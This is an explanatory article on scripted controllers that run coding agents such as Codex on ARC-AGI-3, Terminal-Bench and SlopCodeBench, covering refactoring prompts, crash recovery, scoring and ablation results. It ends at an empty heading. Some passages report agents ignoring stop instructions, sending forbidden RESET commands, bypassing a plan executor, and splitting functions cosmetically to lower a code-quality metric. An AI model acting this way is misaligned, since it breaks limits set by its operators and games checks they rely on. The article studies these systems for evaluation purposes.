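# Scripted Controllers Around Coding Agents: Refactoring Prompts, Recovery After Failure, and the Model's Own Ability

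## What is a scripted controller around a coding agent?

A scripted controller is a small program that runs a coding agent from the outside and does none of the agent's task itself. A coding agent is a language model equipped to read, write and run code over many steps, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code. The controller starts the agent, waits until it stops, checks a few simple facts about the run, and sends one of a few instructions that a developer wrote in advance, such as to keep going, to simplify the code before going on, or to try again after a failure.

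A well-known early version, from July 2025, is a one-line shell loop that repeatedly feeds the same prompt to Claude Code. By June 2026 practitioners were calling the wider practice "loop engineering". In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software repositories and found autonomous agent loops in 217 of them. They also reviewed practitioners' writing about such loops and found claims of large benefits but no systematic evidence for them. Benchmark experiments provide better evidence because a researcher can run the same agent on the same tasks and change only the script.

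### The model, the agent's loop and the script

A coding agent is built around a model, a neural network with fixed weights that takes in text or images and outputs text. The model cannot open a file by itself. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is everything around the model that lets it act (prompts, tools, memory, control logic). Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a harness. They give the harness six jobs: deciding what the model observes, managing its context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking results.

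The control loop is the second layer. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a command to run a test file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop repeats until it meets a stop condition, typically a reply that contains a final answer and no tool call. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven relied mainly on a plain sequence of reasoning, acting and observing, while others built on test-and-repair cycles or a tree search over candidate fixes.

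The controller is the third layer and sits outside that loop. Under the broad definition it is also part of the harness, but it deserves separate treatment because a developer can add it, remove it or reword its messages without changing the agent.

The two outer layers, the harness and the script, act at very different rates. In an invented run of a puzzle game with seven levels, the script launches the agent at 9:00 with a page of instructions. The agent inspects the first screen, writes a short program to pick out the objects on it, tries a move, compares the result with what it expected, edits its notes and tries another. At 10:10 it completes level 1 and ends its turn. By then the harness has called the model 340 times and run 310 commands, 42 of which were moves in the game, while the script has acted only once, to launch the agent.

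The script reads a status file and finds that the game is unfinished, with the agent on level 2 and 42 moves made since the last check. It sends two sentences telling the agent to continue. Twelve minutes later the agent returns a summary of what it might try next but has made no new moves, so the script sends the same two sentences plus a reminder to act. On the third turn the agent loses the level, and the script restarts the level and tells the agent so. During the fourth turn the connection to the model provider drops, the agent's process dies, and the script starts a new one that continues from the saved files.

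Actual runs can last much longer. The most detailed experiments on such controllers come from Sergey Rodionov of the AI organisation SingularityNET, who built them around Codex. The first of the two studies used here, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), reports a median of 4 hours 26 minutes for a single game and a maximum of just over 53 hours.

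### What the script sees, and when it acts

The controller in that July study bases its decisions only on whether the game is unfinished, lost or won, the current level and attempt, the number of actions taken on the level, and whether the agent has acted since the last check. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran a later version unchanged across three kinds of task. That version uses only a flag for whether the task has ended and the number of the latest step. Neither script reads the agent's notes or checks whether the agent's theory of the game makes sense, so an agent that makes pointless moves for an hour still passes the progress test.

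In the invented run the script had to act at four kinds of moment, and these are the places where controllers can differ.

- An ordinary return: the agent has done something new and handed back control with the task unfinished. The usual response is a continuation prompt, a fixed message that sends the agent back to work. Some controllers first send a refactoring prompt, which asks the agent to simplify and generalise what it has written.
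- A stall: the agent returns, or keeps running, without progress by some test that the script can apply. The simplest test is whether the step count has changed.
- A failed attempt: the environment declares the attempt lost. Like the completion of a level, this is an episode boundary, a point where one attempt ends and another can begin.
- A crash: the agent's process dies because of a software or service error. A process that stays alive but shows no activity is strictly a stall, though Rodionov's scripts treat it like a crash and restart it.

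The first two are easy to confuse with success. From outside, an agent that stops and reports that it has finished looks much like one that has given up, so a script that reads only a flag and a step count has to rely on the environment to tell them apart.

### The benchmarks

How much the environment reveals varies a good deal from one benchmark to another.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and gets no instructions, so has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Later levels in each game build on the mechanics of earlier ones. The foundation tested every game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed it.

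The player can use RESET and up to seven numbered actions, which include a few keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. When an attempt is lost, the game enters a state called GAME_OVER, and the server then rejects everything except RESET, according to ARC Prize's documentation. RESET restarts the current level and counts as an action. In Rodionov's set-up, it cannot return the player to a completed level. This environment is convenient for a controller, which can detect failure from the game state and has only one legal response to it.

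When the benchmark appeared, the best models scored below 1 percent. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent. The controller experiments used earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, most of which still had room to improve. The experiments used only the 25 public games. ARC Prize describes these as easier than its private games in its paper, but harder than its semi-private set in its current testing policy, so scores on public and non-public games are not interchangeable. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the public games, so their training data may have included them. This would affect the absolute scores more than a comparison of two controllers around the same model.

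SWE-bench Verified is closer to ordinary programming. It consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the repository and the issue text, edits the code, and submits a patch, which passes or fails tests the agent has not seen. Rombaut points to evidence that overly detailed issue descriptions inflate the results.

Terminal-Bench tests practical work on the command line. Version 2.1, which Rodionov used in the October study, has 89 tasks, each with a time limit. The agent types into a terminal and reads the screen. When it signals that it is finished or runs out of time, a checking program inspects the result. Programs in the terminal keep running while the model generates a response, so extra prompts use up time the task may need.

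Both of these benchmarks give the official result only after the run ends. During the run, the controller gets no failure signal like ARC-AGI-3's GAME_OVER unless its developer adds one, for instance by running the tests the agent is allowed to see. Rules for what to do after a failed attempt may therefore work well in ARC-AGI-3 but never be triggered in benchmarks without such a signal.

The October study adds a second game environment, AGI Maze, in which the agent explores a text-based maze to find a key, a treasure and the exit. Rodionov scores the agent with a formula modelled on ARC-AGI-3's. A solved maze earns full marks if the agent used at most 70 percent of a reference number of moves, and fewer marks as the count rises above that. The threshold comes from eight games by one practised player, so it does not measure typical human performance.

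### Counting actions and counting tokens

The ARC-AGI-3 score is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. It compares the number of actions the agent took on a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. The baseline is the action count of the median person who completed the level on a first encounter (the slower of the two middle players when the number is even). The score for a completed level is

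$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

and a level that the agent did not complete scores zero. Take a real case. In a run that Rodionov later discarded because the host computer had rebooted, an agent needed 1,008 actions for a level with a human baseline of 61. The ratio is 61/1,008, or about 0.061, and its square is 0.0037. The agent solved the level and earned 0.37 percent of the credit for it. With 122 actions, twice the baseline, it would have earned 25 percent.

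The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. The equation as printed also squares the cap, which would allow 132 percent for a level, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both put the maximum at 115 percent. The discrepancy affects only levels that an agent completes in fewer actions than the baseline.

Later levels weigh more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

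$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

An agent that completes four out of five levels can score at most 10/15, however efficiently it plays. The overall RHAE is the mean over all games. ARC Prize has changed the rules once, moving the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raising the cap from 1.0 to 1.15. Scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

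Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning, tool calls and work on the agent's own files are free. A controller can make an agent rewrite its code for an hour between two moves without costing it a fraction of a point, and that makes RHAE a poor guide to what a result cost. Rodionov therefore also reports cost tokens, a weighted count of the text that goes into and comes out of the model:

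$$C = O + \frac{F}{6} + \frac{K}{60}$$

Here $O$ is the number of output tokens, $K$ is the number of input tokens the provider had cached from earlier calls, and $F$ is the number of remaining input tokens, called fresh. The weights follow OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, under which an output token costs six times as much as a fresh input token and sixty times as much as a cached one.

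Suppose a run uses 12 million input tokens, 11.4 million of them cached, and produces 150,000 output tokens. The cached input contributes 190,000 cost tokens, the fresh input 100,000 and the output 150,000, for a total of 440,000. At GPT-5.5's list price, that is about $13. Without caching, the same run would total 2.15 million cost tokens. The figure therefore depends on caching, which has little to do with how much work the agent did, and Rodionov warns against treating it as the amount actually charged. In preliminary tests through OpenAI's paid interface, where fewer tokens came from the cache, the real cost was about five times the projection. The figure is more useful for comparing runs made under the same conditions.

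### Three ways a script could raise a score

If an agent scores higher with a controller than without one, and the controller contains no rules or solutions for the task, what does the score measure?

The script may have raised the score by supplying a procedure. A refactoring prompt tells the agent to replace special cases with general rules, a sound practice that the model could have followed unprompted but perhaps did not. If so, the model was already able to use the method but didn't do so by default, and the higher score reflects the model and the procedure together. A stronger model might follow the same procedure unprompted and gain nothing from the script.

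The controller may instead have helped by adding computation. Every message triggers another round of model calls, and more reasoning often helps regardless of the message. If that fully explains the improvement, the wording hardly matters, and spending the same money on a higher reasoning setting or a second attempt might have worked as well. The score then measures what the model can do at a certain price, and comparing it with a cheaper run as though only the prompts differed is misleading.

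The third possibility is that the agent stopped for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of the task. This can happen because of a service error, a frozen process, or a turn that ends with a progress report. A script that restarts the agent prevents these accidental stops from counting as failures. In such cases, the score without the controller understates the model's ability.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A useful procedure should beat an empty "continue" that uses the same amount of computation. Extra computation should help about equally under any wording, and protection against accidents should help mainly in runs that would otherwise have ended early. But all three can affect a single run, and ordinary benchmark tables rarely separate even the harness's effect from the model's. Rombaut cites a comparison of two agents in which one ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the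 other on DeepSeek-V3, so differences in their behaviour could not be attributed to either the harness or the model.

Rodionov holds the model fixed, which removes that problem but not the others. The October study compared four versions of an agent on ARC-AGI-3, and at every combination of model and reasoning setting, the versions with higher average scores also had higher average costs. This is some evidence for the second explanation, but higher scores can also cause higher costs, since an agent that reaches level 5 has more left to do than one that the script stopped at level 2. Rodionov concludes that the experiments cannot separate better use of information from additional inference.

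## What does a controller do at each stop, failure and crash?

The controller from the July ARC-AGI-3 study has a short set of rules, and later versions changed only parts of them. It first sends the agent one long message with the task, the first screen of the game and a stop instruction. The stop instruction tells the agent to keep working until it completes the level or reaches GAME_OVER, then stop acting and report back. After that, the controller acts only when the agent returns.

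### The control flow

In simplified form, the July version works like this:

```
send(task prompt + stop instruction + first screen)
idle = 0

whenever the agent returns:
    read game state, level, attempt, action counts

    if game solved, or 1,500 actions on this level:
        end the run

    if state is GAME_OVER:
        idle = 0
        send(failure-analysis prompt)
        refactor()
        issue RESET
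        send(continuation prompt + reset notice + new screen)

    else if the agent has acted since the last check:
        idle = 0
        refactor()
        send(continuation prompt)

    else:
        idle = idle + 1
        if idle == 2: end the run
        refactor()
        send(continuation prompt + reminder to move)

refactor():
    level 1, or under 10 actions into the first try at level 2:
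        send(one short refactoring prompt)
    otherwise:
        send(four refactoring prompts, one after another)
```

Each `send` starts a turn and waits for the agent to hand back control, so the four refactoring prompts take four complete turns. The first three are requests to simplify the agent's world model (its working account of the game's rules), each broader than the last, and the fourth is about the code that plans moves. None includes an instruction to resume playing. Two of the study's four agent variants run the same loop without any `refactor()` calls.

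The script treats an agent that has completed a level the same way as one that has stopped halfway through a level to ask a question. The game moves on to the next level by itself, so in both cases the script finds an unfinished game. The level number affects only the prompt's wording and the amount of refactoring. On level 1, the continuation prompt calls the game a "simple visual puzzle" and suggests looking at the images. On later levels, it asks the agent to think in terms of its world model. Both versions repeat the stop instruction.

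After a loss, the July controller has the agent explain the failure and refactor while the game is still in GAME_OVER, then issues RESET. The first version, from May, reset the level, showed the agent the new screen and then asked for refactoring (Rodionov, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, 2026). The agent loses no information by refactoring before the reset, because the games are deterministic and every attempt starts from the same screen.

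Rodionov chose the limit of 1,500 actions per level; ARC-AGI-3 has no such limit. Among the public games, the largest human baseline for one level is 578 actions, and nine levels have baselines of at least 300. An agent that finished the level with the largest baseline on its 1,500th action would earn (578/1,500)², or about 15 percent, of the credit for that level. It would earn even less on a level with a lower baseline, so stopping at the limit loses little credit for the level itself. The agent loses more by never playing the later levels, which carry more weight.

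### Recovery after a crash

If the agent's process dies or freezes, the agent never returns and the loop's script has nothing to check, so a second program, the recovery supervisor, monitors the run from outside. The July supervisor restarts the controller when a process exits unexpectedly or when it has detected no activity for more than 30 minutes, unless the run has already met a stopping condition. The controller restarts in a recovery mode, which launches a new agent process.

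The game server keeps running through a crash, so the game stays where the agent left it. The record of past moves and the agent's files also survive, but the conversation is lost. The new agent receives the original task prompt plus a recovery prompt, which contains a notice of the interruption and instructions to review its notes and the state of the game. The controller then sends the usual refactoring and continuation prompts. If the game was in GAME_OVER when the crash happened, the controller resets the level before the agent continues.

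After such a restart, the agent has only its files and loses any ideas it hadn't written down. The task prompt requires a description of the world model, a log of hypotheses and evidence for each level, and a short report after each solved level, so a good deal survives if the agent has kept these up to date. Losing the conversation probably hurts the text-only variant most, because that agent doesn't have to save its code and can reuse snippets from earlier in the conversation.

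Rodionov's October version normally reopens the saved conversation instead, but the supervisor starts a new one if the crash comes before the agent has taken any action in the environment. OpenAI documents a Codex command that lets a script resume either the latest session or one chosen by its ID. Resuming preserves half-finished reasoning, but also any mistaken theory the agent had settled on, so a fresh start might occasionally help. Neither study compared the two methods.

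In July, a second return without action ends the run for good. In October the controller exits at the same point, but the supervisor restarts it, as it does any controller that exits while the task is still open. Rodionov describes these restarts as a consequence of a mechanism meant mainly for technical failures. The October reminder warns an idle agent that "the run will stop" if it makes no progress, which is slightly untrue because several restarts may follow.

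Both versions allow ten recoveries per run, and in the October version crashes and idle exits count toward the same ten. The limit dates from the May version, where Rodionov intended it for brief service failures and expected an outage of several hours to end the run anyway. Interruptions that the supervisor could not repair, such as long outages and exhausted usage allowances, were common in that study. With GPT-5.5, the agent left ten of the 25 games unfinished, seven because of an interruption and three because it reached the action limit. In one of the seven, the agent had completed level 7 of 8 but had not made a move on the last.

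The May results kept those games at the score they had reached, which understates what the agent could have done with a reliable service. For ARC-AGI-3, the later studies discard and repeat the whole set of 25 games when one run fails beyond repair. Rodionov explains that repeating only the broken run would raise the average, because a struggling agent runs for longer and so has more time to crash.

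Restarting does not help when the same error keeps coming back. In 18 of the October Terminal-Bench runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex returned an error for content flagged as a possible cybersecurity risk. Twelve of these runs used all ten recoveries and stopped. Eleven of the twelve scored zero, and the other passed the official tests with the work it had already done.

### One playthrough, message by message

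In a hypothetical six-level game played by a variant that refactors, the script sends the opening message, and the agent completes level 1 in 30 moves and returns. The script reads the game state, which shows that the game is unfinished and on the first attempt at level 2, with no moves made there. It sends the short refactoring prompt and then a continuation prompt.

The agent loses level 2 after 55 moves and returns with the game in GAME_OVER. The script sends the failure-analysis prompt and the four longer refactoring prompts, issues RESET, and sends a continuation prompt with the new screen and a notice that the level has restarted. On the second attempt the agent makes 12 moves and returns with a question about a coloured bar at the edge of the screen. Nobody reads the question, and because the 12 moves count as progress, the script sends four refactoring prompts and a continuation prompt.

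This time the agent spends its whole turn comparing theories and returns without making a move. The script sends the four refactoring prompts again, followed by the continuation prompt and the reminder to move. Another return without a move would end the run, but the agent works out that the bar is a timer and completes level 2. It then ignores the stop instruction and continues into level 3, so the script can't send any prompts between the levels.

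Nine moves into level 3, the model provider's service fails and the agent's process exits. The supervisor uses the first of its ten recoveries. A new agent receives the task prompt with the recovery prompt, then four refactoring prompts, then a continuation prompt.

The script has now sent 25 messages, 17 of which ask for refactoring. Under the same circumstances, the text-only variant would have received eight.

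### Requests and enforced limits

The agent in this example broke a rule by playing on into level 3. Most of the July controller's boundaries are sentences in a prompt, because the script has no control over the agent during a turn. In real runs, Codex sometimes carries on into the next level too, and occasionally it sends RESET itself even though the task prompt forbids this. Nothing prevents it from making game moves during a refactoring turn either. The script does not undo any of this. When the agent next returns, the script reads the game's state and picks the matching branch.

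This matters for experiments because the agent partly determines how much of the treatment it receives, so two runs of the same variant can differ considerably in how many refactoring prompts they get. An agent that plays three levels in one turn gets one round of prompts, while one that ends its turn after each level gets three.

A stray RESET can do more damage because it can restart the whole game. According to ARC Prize's *Actions* and the accompanying interface reference, RESET restarts only the current level if the player has acted since the last change of level, but otherwise it restarts the whole game. The whole game restarted in one of the May runs with GPT-5.4, after the agent had completed five of eight levels. Rodionov treated the restart as the end of the run and ignored everything after it. The agent had earned 41.67 percent (15/36), the maximum for five of the eight levels,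 and could earn no more. In the July set-up, RESET can no longer restart the whole game.

A developer who wants to enforce a rule has to put it in the game client or the environment, because those components handle every action. The May controller could not stop the agent at exactly 1,500 actions, and one run reached 1,586 on a single level. In the October version, the environment ends the game once the count passes 1,500. The main July version counted any moves the agent sent after a loss, between GAME_OVER and RESET, and a follow-up version added a client rule that rejects them.

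The controllers did not enforce other requirements. One July variant comes with programs that check whether the agent's model reproduces every recorded screen. The agent is prompted to run them after each change, but the controller never runs them itself. The May version had a stricter tool, a plan executor that played a sequence of moves and stopped as soon as the game differed from the agent's prediction, but the agent could bypass it by sending moves directly to the game. In October, Rodionov tested a variant that leaves RESET to the script. Only the prompt bans the agent from using RESET, and the client would still accept the command.

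An enforced rule is more reliable, but it also applies in cases where it is wrong. For example, if a client blocked RESET until GAME_OVER, an agent that recognised early that an attempt would fail could not save moves by resetting sooner.

### Checking progress without checking quality

Because the controller never judges the agent's work, a developer can reuse it unchanged on new tasks, as Rodionov did in October. The results are also easier to interpret, since any specific insight into a game must have come from the agent and not the script. If a second model commented on the agent's notes, a higher score might partly reflect that model's ability.

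However, the progress test can record progress when there is none and miss it when there is some. In the May study, GPT-5.5 made 1,586 moves on the first level of one game without completing it and scored zero for the game. If the agent had returned after every ten moves, the script would have recorded progress each time. The July follow-up has a somewhat better test, which triggers an extra prompt at a reset if the agent has spent more than 50 further actions on the same level. This test still only counts actions, but it responds when many actions have not completed the level.

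The test can also fail an agent that is doing well. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves against the score but not thinking, so the agent's best choice may be to use a whole turn to rework its theory. The July script responds to such a turn with a warning that ends "If you do not move, you will lose", and a second such turn ends the run. To be safe, the agent has to make a move that may lower its score. The 30-minute rule has a similar weakness, because a long search that produces no output could look like a frozen process. The idle branch was rarely triggered in the July runs, so it probably lost them few points.

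The same test also means different things in different environments. In a puzzle game, an action at least changes the situation or counts against the agent. In Terminal-Bench, reading the screen is an action, so an agent can satisfy the October controller by rereading a terminal where nothing has happened. Rereading is sensible while a long program is still running, but an agent that has run out of ideas can do it too, and the step count is the same in both cases.

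## Does asking the agent to refactor help?

In the playthrough above, 17 of the script's 25 messages asked the agent to refactor. Such messages roughly double the cost of a run, and the ARC-AGI-3 experiments provide only weak evidence that they help. In ordinary software, they tend to produce tidier code, but there is little evidence that more of the code works.

### Why a simpler program might predict better

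An agent that has made a few dozen moves in an unfamiliar game can write many programs that reproduce everything it has seen. Suppose that a red tile opened a red door on level 1, and a blue tile opened a blue door on level 2. One program lists the position of each tile and of the door it opened. Another uses a single rule that a tile opens the door of the same colour. Both programs match every recorded screen, but only the second predicts what a green tile will do on level 3.

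The minimum description length principle makes this preference precise. Among the hypotheses $H$ that could explain the data $D$, it selects the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of further bits needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. The list of tiles and doors gets longer with every level, while the colour rule stays the same length. A rule that is too simple does badly on the second term, because every wrong prediction takes extra bits to correct.

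Rodionov's controller computes neither term. The prompts tell the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, move level-specific facts into data, and keep the simplest explanation that fits, and the agent judges whether it has done so. Rodionov calls this a practical proxy for the principle. The formula penalizes lost accuracy, whereas an agent with no checking program can shorten its code and break a prediction that used to be right without noticing.

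The prompts also do more than ask for simpler code. One opens with "The underlying game mechanics is very simple", which is a hint about this benchmark. Another tells the agent to look again at the screens of earlier levels. So if the score rises after refactoring, the simpler program may be the cause, but so may the hint, the second look or the extra thinking.

### From a bundled agent to an ablation

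Rodionov's agent from May 2026 received refactoring prompts, but it also had to maintain an executable world model (a Python program that predicts what each move will do), check that program against recorded screens, and play its moves through the plan executor. With GPT-5.5, it scored 58.12 percent RHAE and fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. With GPT-5.4, it scored 41.29 percent and fully solved eight.

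These results showed that the package could work, but not which parts helped, because Rodionov reported no version with a part removed. In preliminary tests, simpler versions had seemed to do about as well. Rodionov left those tests out because the early set-up leaked information to the agent, and called for a clean ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one part of a system to measure its effect.

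The July study is that ablation. Rodionov built a simpler family of four agents, each with the requirements of the one before it plus something new:

- The text-only variant keeps a written description of the game's rules. It can still write and run throwaway scripts.
- The executable variant must also maintain a program that simulates the game and plans moves, organised however the agent likes.
- The refactoring variant has the same task, and the controller sends it refactoring prompts.
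- The verification variant adds a fixed program structure and tools that check the program against recorded screens.

The controller sends the refactoring prompts on the schedule already described. In response to the four longer prompts, the agent first removes distinctions that the evidence does not require. It then lists every rule that looks ad hoc and questions each one. Next, it tries to state the goal of the game in one sentence and the mechanics in a few. Finally, it rewrites the planner to use one method for all levels.

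Each variant ran with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at "high" and "xhigh" reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Each of the 16 combinations of variant, model and effort played each of the 25 games once, for 400 playthroughs in total. The table gives the mean RHAE, with millions of cost tokens for all 25 games in brackets.

| Model and effort | Text-only | Executable | Refactoring | Verification |
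|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81.3) | 33.54 (66.4) | 30.60 (127.3) | 39.16 (147.7) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (97.7) | 44.72 (103.6) | 53.10 (176.5) | 53.72 (204.0) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63.2) | 51.16 (53.9) | 58.35 (138.1) | 65.64 (205.1) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (68.2) | 69.70 (74.0) | 73.09 (163.5) | 74.78 (222.1) |

Comparing the two middle columns tests refactoring directly. From the top row to the bottom, adding the prompts changed the score by -2.94, +8.38, +7.19 and +3.39 points, and multiplied the cost by 1.9, 1.7, 2.6 and 2.2. The number of unsolved levels, out of 183, fell in every row, from 92 to 88, 73 to 59, 53 to 34 and 17 to 14. In the top row, the agent completed four more levels with the prompts but scored lower, which is possible because RHAE also depends on which levels the agent completes and how many moves it needs.

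### How solid is the gain?

Rodionov had expected that repeated refactoring could harm an agent that has not yet formed a stable account of the game, especially one that must also design its own program structure. This is a plausible explanation for the loss in the weakest setting. But the loss depends on one game, on which the executable variant scored 94.68 and the refactoring variant scored zero. Without that game, the refactoring variant would have been ahead by about 0.9 points. It scored higher on 15 of the 25 games and lower on nine, and in the other three settings it scored 100 on the game it failed here.

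The gains are uncertain for the same reason. Differences of 50 points or more on a single game are common in both directions, and one run per game is not enough to tell a lucky playthrough from a better method. Treating the 25 games as a sample gives a standard error for the difference of about 7.5 points in each GPT-5.4 setting and 5 to 6 points in each GPT-5.5 setting. None of the four differences reaches 1.5 standard errors. The average gain over all four settings is 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 or 3 points to a gain of about 10.

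The benefit of refactoring also depends on which variant it is compared with. With GPT-5.5, refactoring only brings the executable variant back level with the text-only one. The refactoring variant scores 58.35 against the text-only variant's 58.85 at high effort, and 73.09 against 72.51 at xhigh, but it costs 2.2 and 2.4 times as much. On these figures, the requirement to maintain a simulator did some harm and the refactoring prompts undid it, so a developer using GPT-5.5 could have skipped both. The best case for the prompts is GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort, where the refactoring variant beat the text-only variant by 12.4 points at 1.8 times the cost.

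Extra computation might have helped more if it had gone to a higher effort setting instead of refactoring prompts. The executable variant with GPT-5.5 gained 18.5 points at 1.4 times the cost when it moved from high to xhigh effort. Adding refactoring prompts at high effort gained 7.2 points at 2.6 times the cost.

Two missing experiments would help settle whether refactoring prompts are useful. The first, which Rodionov names, would give refactoring prompts to a text-only agent. This would show whether simplification helps when there is no simulator to simplify. The second would replace the refactoring prompts with the same number of neutral messages, which would separate the effect of refactoring from that of the extra turns.

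### What the verification treatment added

The verification variant came first in all four settings. If the four variants were equally good, a variant chosen in advance would come first in all four about once in 256 such studies, so the complete treatment probably helps. It beat the refactoring variant by 0.62 to 8.56 points and cost 1.2 to 1.5 times as much.

Three things changed at once. First, the agent had to divide its program into four parts with fixed interfaces: an engine that applies the game's rules, code that reconstructs a level's starting state, a renderer that draws the predicted screen, and a planner. Second, it received templates for these parts and tools to replay old attempts, rebuild past states and draw screens. Third, it received two checking programs.

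The main checking program replays every recorded attempt from level 1 onwards and requires the predicted screen to match the real one in all 4,096 cells after each move, except for screens that end an attempt. The other program runs the planner on each completed level and requires a plan that wins in the agent's own simulation. If the agent cannot explain a visual detail, it can patch the drawing, but the checker then prints a warning that the model is still missing something. Passing these checks shows that the model fits past play, but it can still be wrong about positions the agent has not reached.

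Any of these changes could have raised the score. The checks may have exposed false theories, the templates may have saved the agent from designing a structure, and the tools may have made old evidence easier to study. The refactoring prompts could also work differently alongside these changes, since the next check now reveals a simplification that breaks a prediction. The verification variant's largest lead is consistent with this idea, because it came with GPT-5.4 at high effort, where refactoring without checks had done worst. But Rodionov never ran verification without refactoring, so the prompts may account for much of the treatment's success or none of it.

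Single runs also make this comparison less reliable. On one game with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, the verification variant scored 4.76, while the text-only and refactoring variants scored 90.56 and 100. Rodionov attributes the low score to tunnel vision in that playthrough, because the same variant did much better on the same game in the other settings. That failure lowered the verification variant's average by 3 to 4 points, about twice its lead over the refactoring variant in that setting.

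A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could finish the games without any of this. At its "max" effort, a newer text-only variant completed all 183 levels and scored 95.97, using 30.6 million cost tokens. The full treatment scored 98.77 and used 103.5 million. At xhigh effort the gap in scores was wider, with 92.34 for the text-only variant and 98.97 for the full treatment, and the text-only variant left five levels unsolved.

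### Refactoring prompts in ordinary software

Rodionov's results show how well the agents played but not whether their programs became simpler. Studies of ordinary software measure the code directly. Refactoring also has a different purpose in those studies, because the program is the product rather than a tool for predicting a game's next level, and a clean structure is supposed to make it easier to extend.

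*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of extension with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and must extend the code it wrote earlier without seeing the earlier conversation or the tests. It passes a checkpoint only if its code passes all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints.

The benchmark measures decay partly through erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few complicated functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which is one more than its number of yes-or-no decisions. Its mass is this complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of complexity 20 with 100 lines, and five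 functions of complexity 4 with 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 16 each, so erosion is 200/280, or 0.71.

With a plain instruction to solve the task, erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Orlanski and colleagues then tried two prompts about code quality. The "anti-slop" prompt lists bad habits to avoid, such as very large functions and heavy nesting. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct, and then refactor.

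| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed | Mean erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | $0.66 |
| | anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | $0.73 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | $0.72 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | $0.90 |
| | plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | $1.68 |
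| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code much less eroded, but no model passed more checkpoints with them. The prompts mostly lowered the starting level of decay without changing its pace, which averaged 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved from start to finish. The drop in passed checkpoints is less certain than the improvement in structure. For GPT-5.5, the drop was from 29 checkpoints to 18, based on one run of each.

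These prompts arrive once per checkpoint, together with the task. A controller can also repeat its request during the work and make it specific, as in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026). After every turn that changed code, a script measured the changed functions and sent the agent a list of those with a complexity above 6. In a control that the July ablation lacks, the agent received the same instructions equally often but without the measurements.

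This feedback did stop the decay, at least by the benchmark's measure. On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, final erosion under the bare reminder was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash, 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the measurements, it fell below 0.01 for all four. For Haiku, the repeated general reminder alone had already cut erosion from about 0.43 to 0.05. Without the reminder-only control, readers would have attributed that drop to the measurements.

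Some of this improvement is cosmetic. In the example above, an agent could split the function of complexity 20 into four functions of complexity 5 or 6, and erosion would drop from 0.71 to zero even though the program's logic would stay the same. When Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that had only one caller back into that caller, 8 to 18 percent of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Splitting doesn't explain all of the improvement, because total branching in those three models' code also fell by 14 to 21 percent.

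The effect on hidden tests was too small to detect. When the agent received reports on both complexity and test coverage, the share of tests passed changed by -1.7 points on SlopCodeBench, with a 95 percent interval from -3.6 to +0.1. On Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from specifications, it changed by +3.1 points, with an interval from -0.1 to +6.3. However, a second analysis of the SlopCodeBench results found a small loss.

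### How refactoring can break working code

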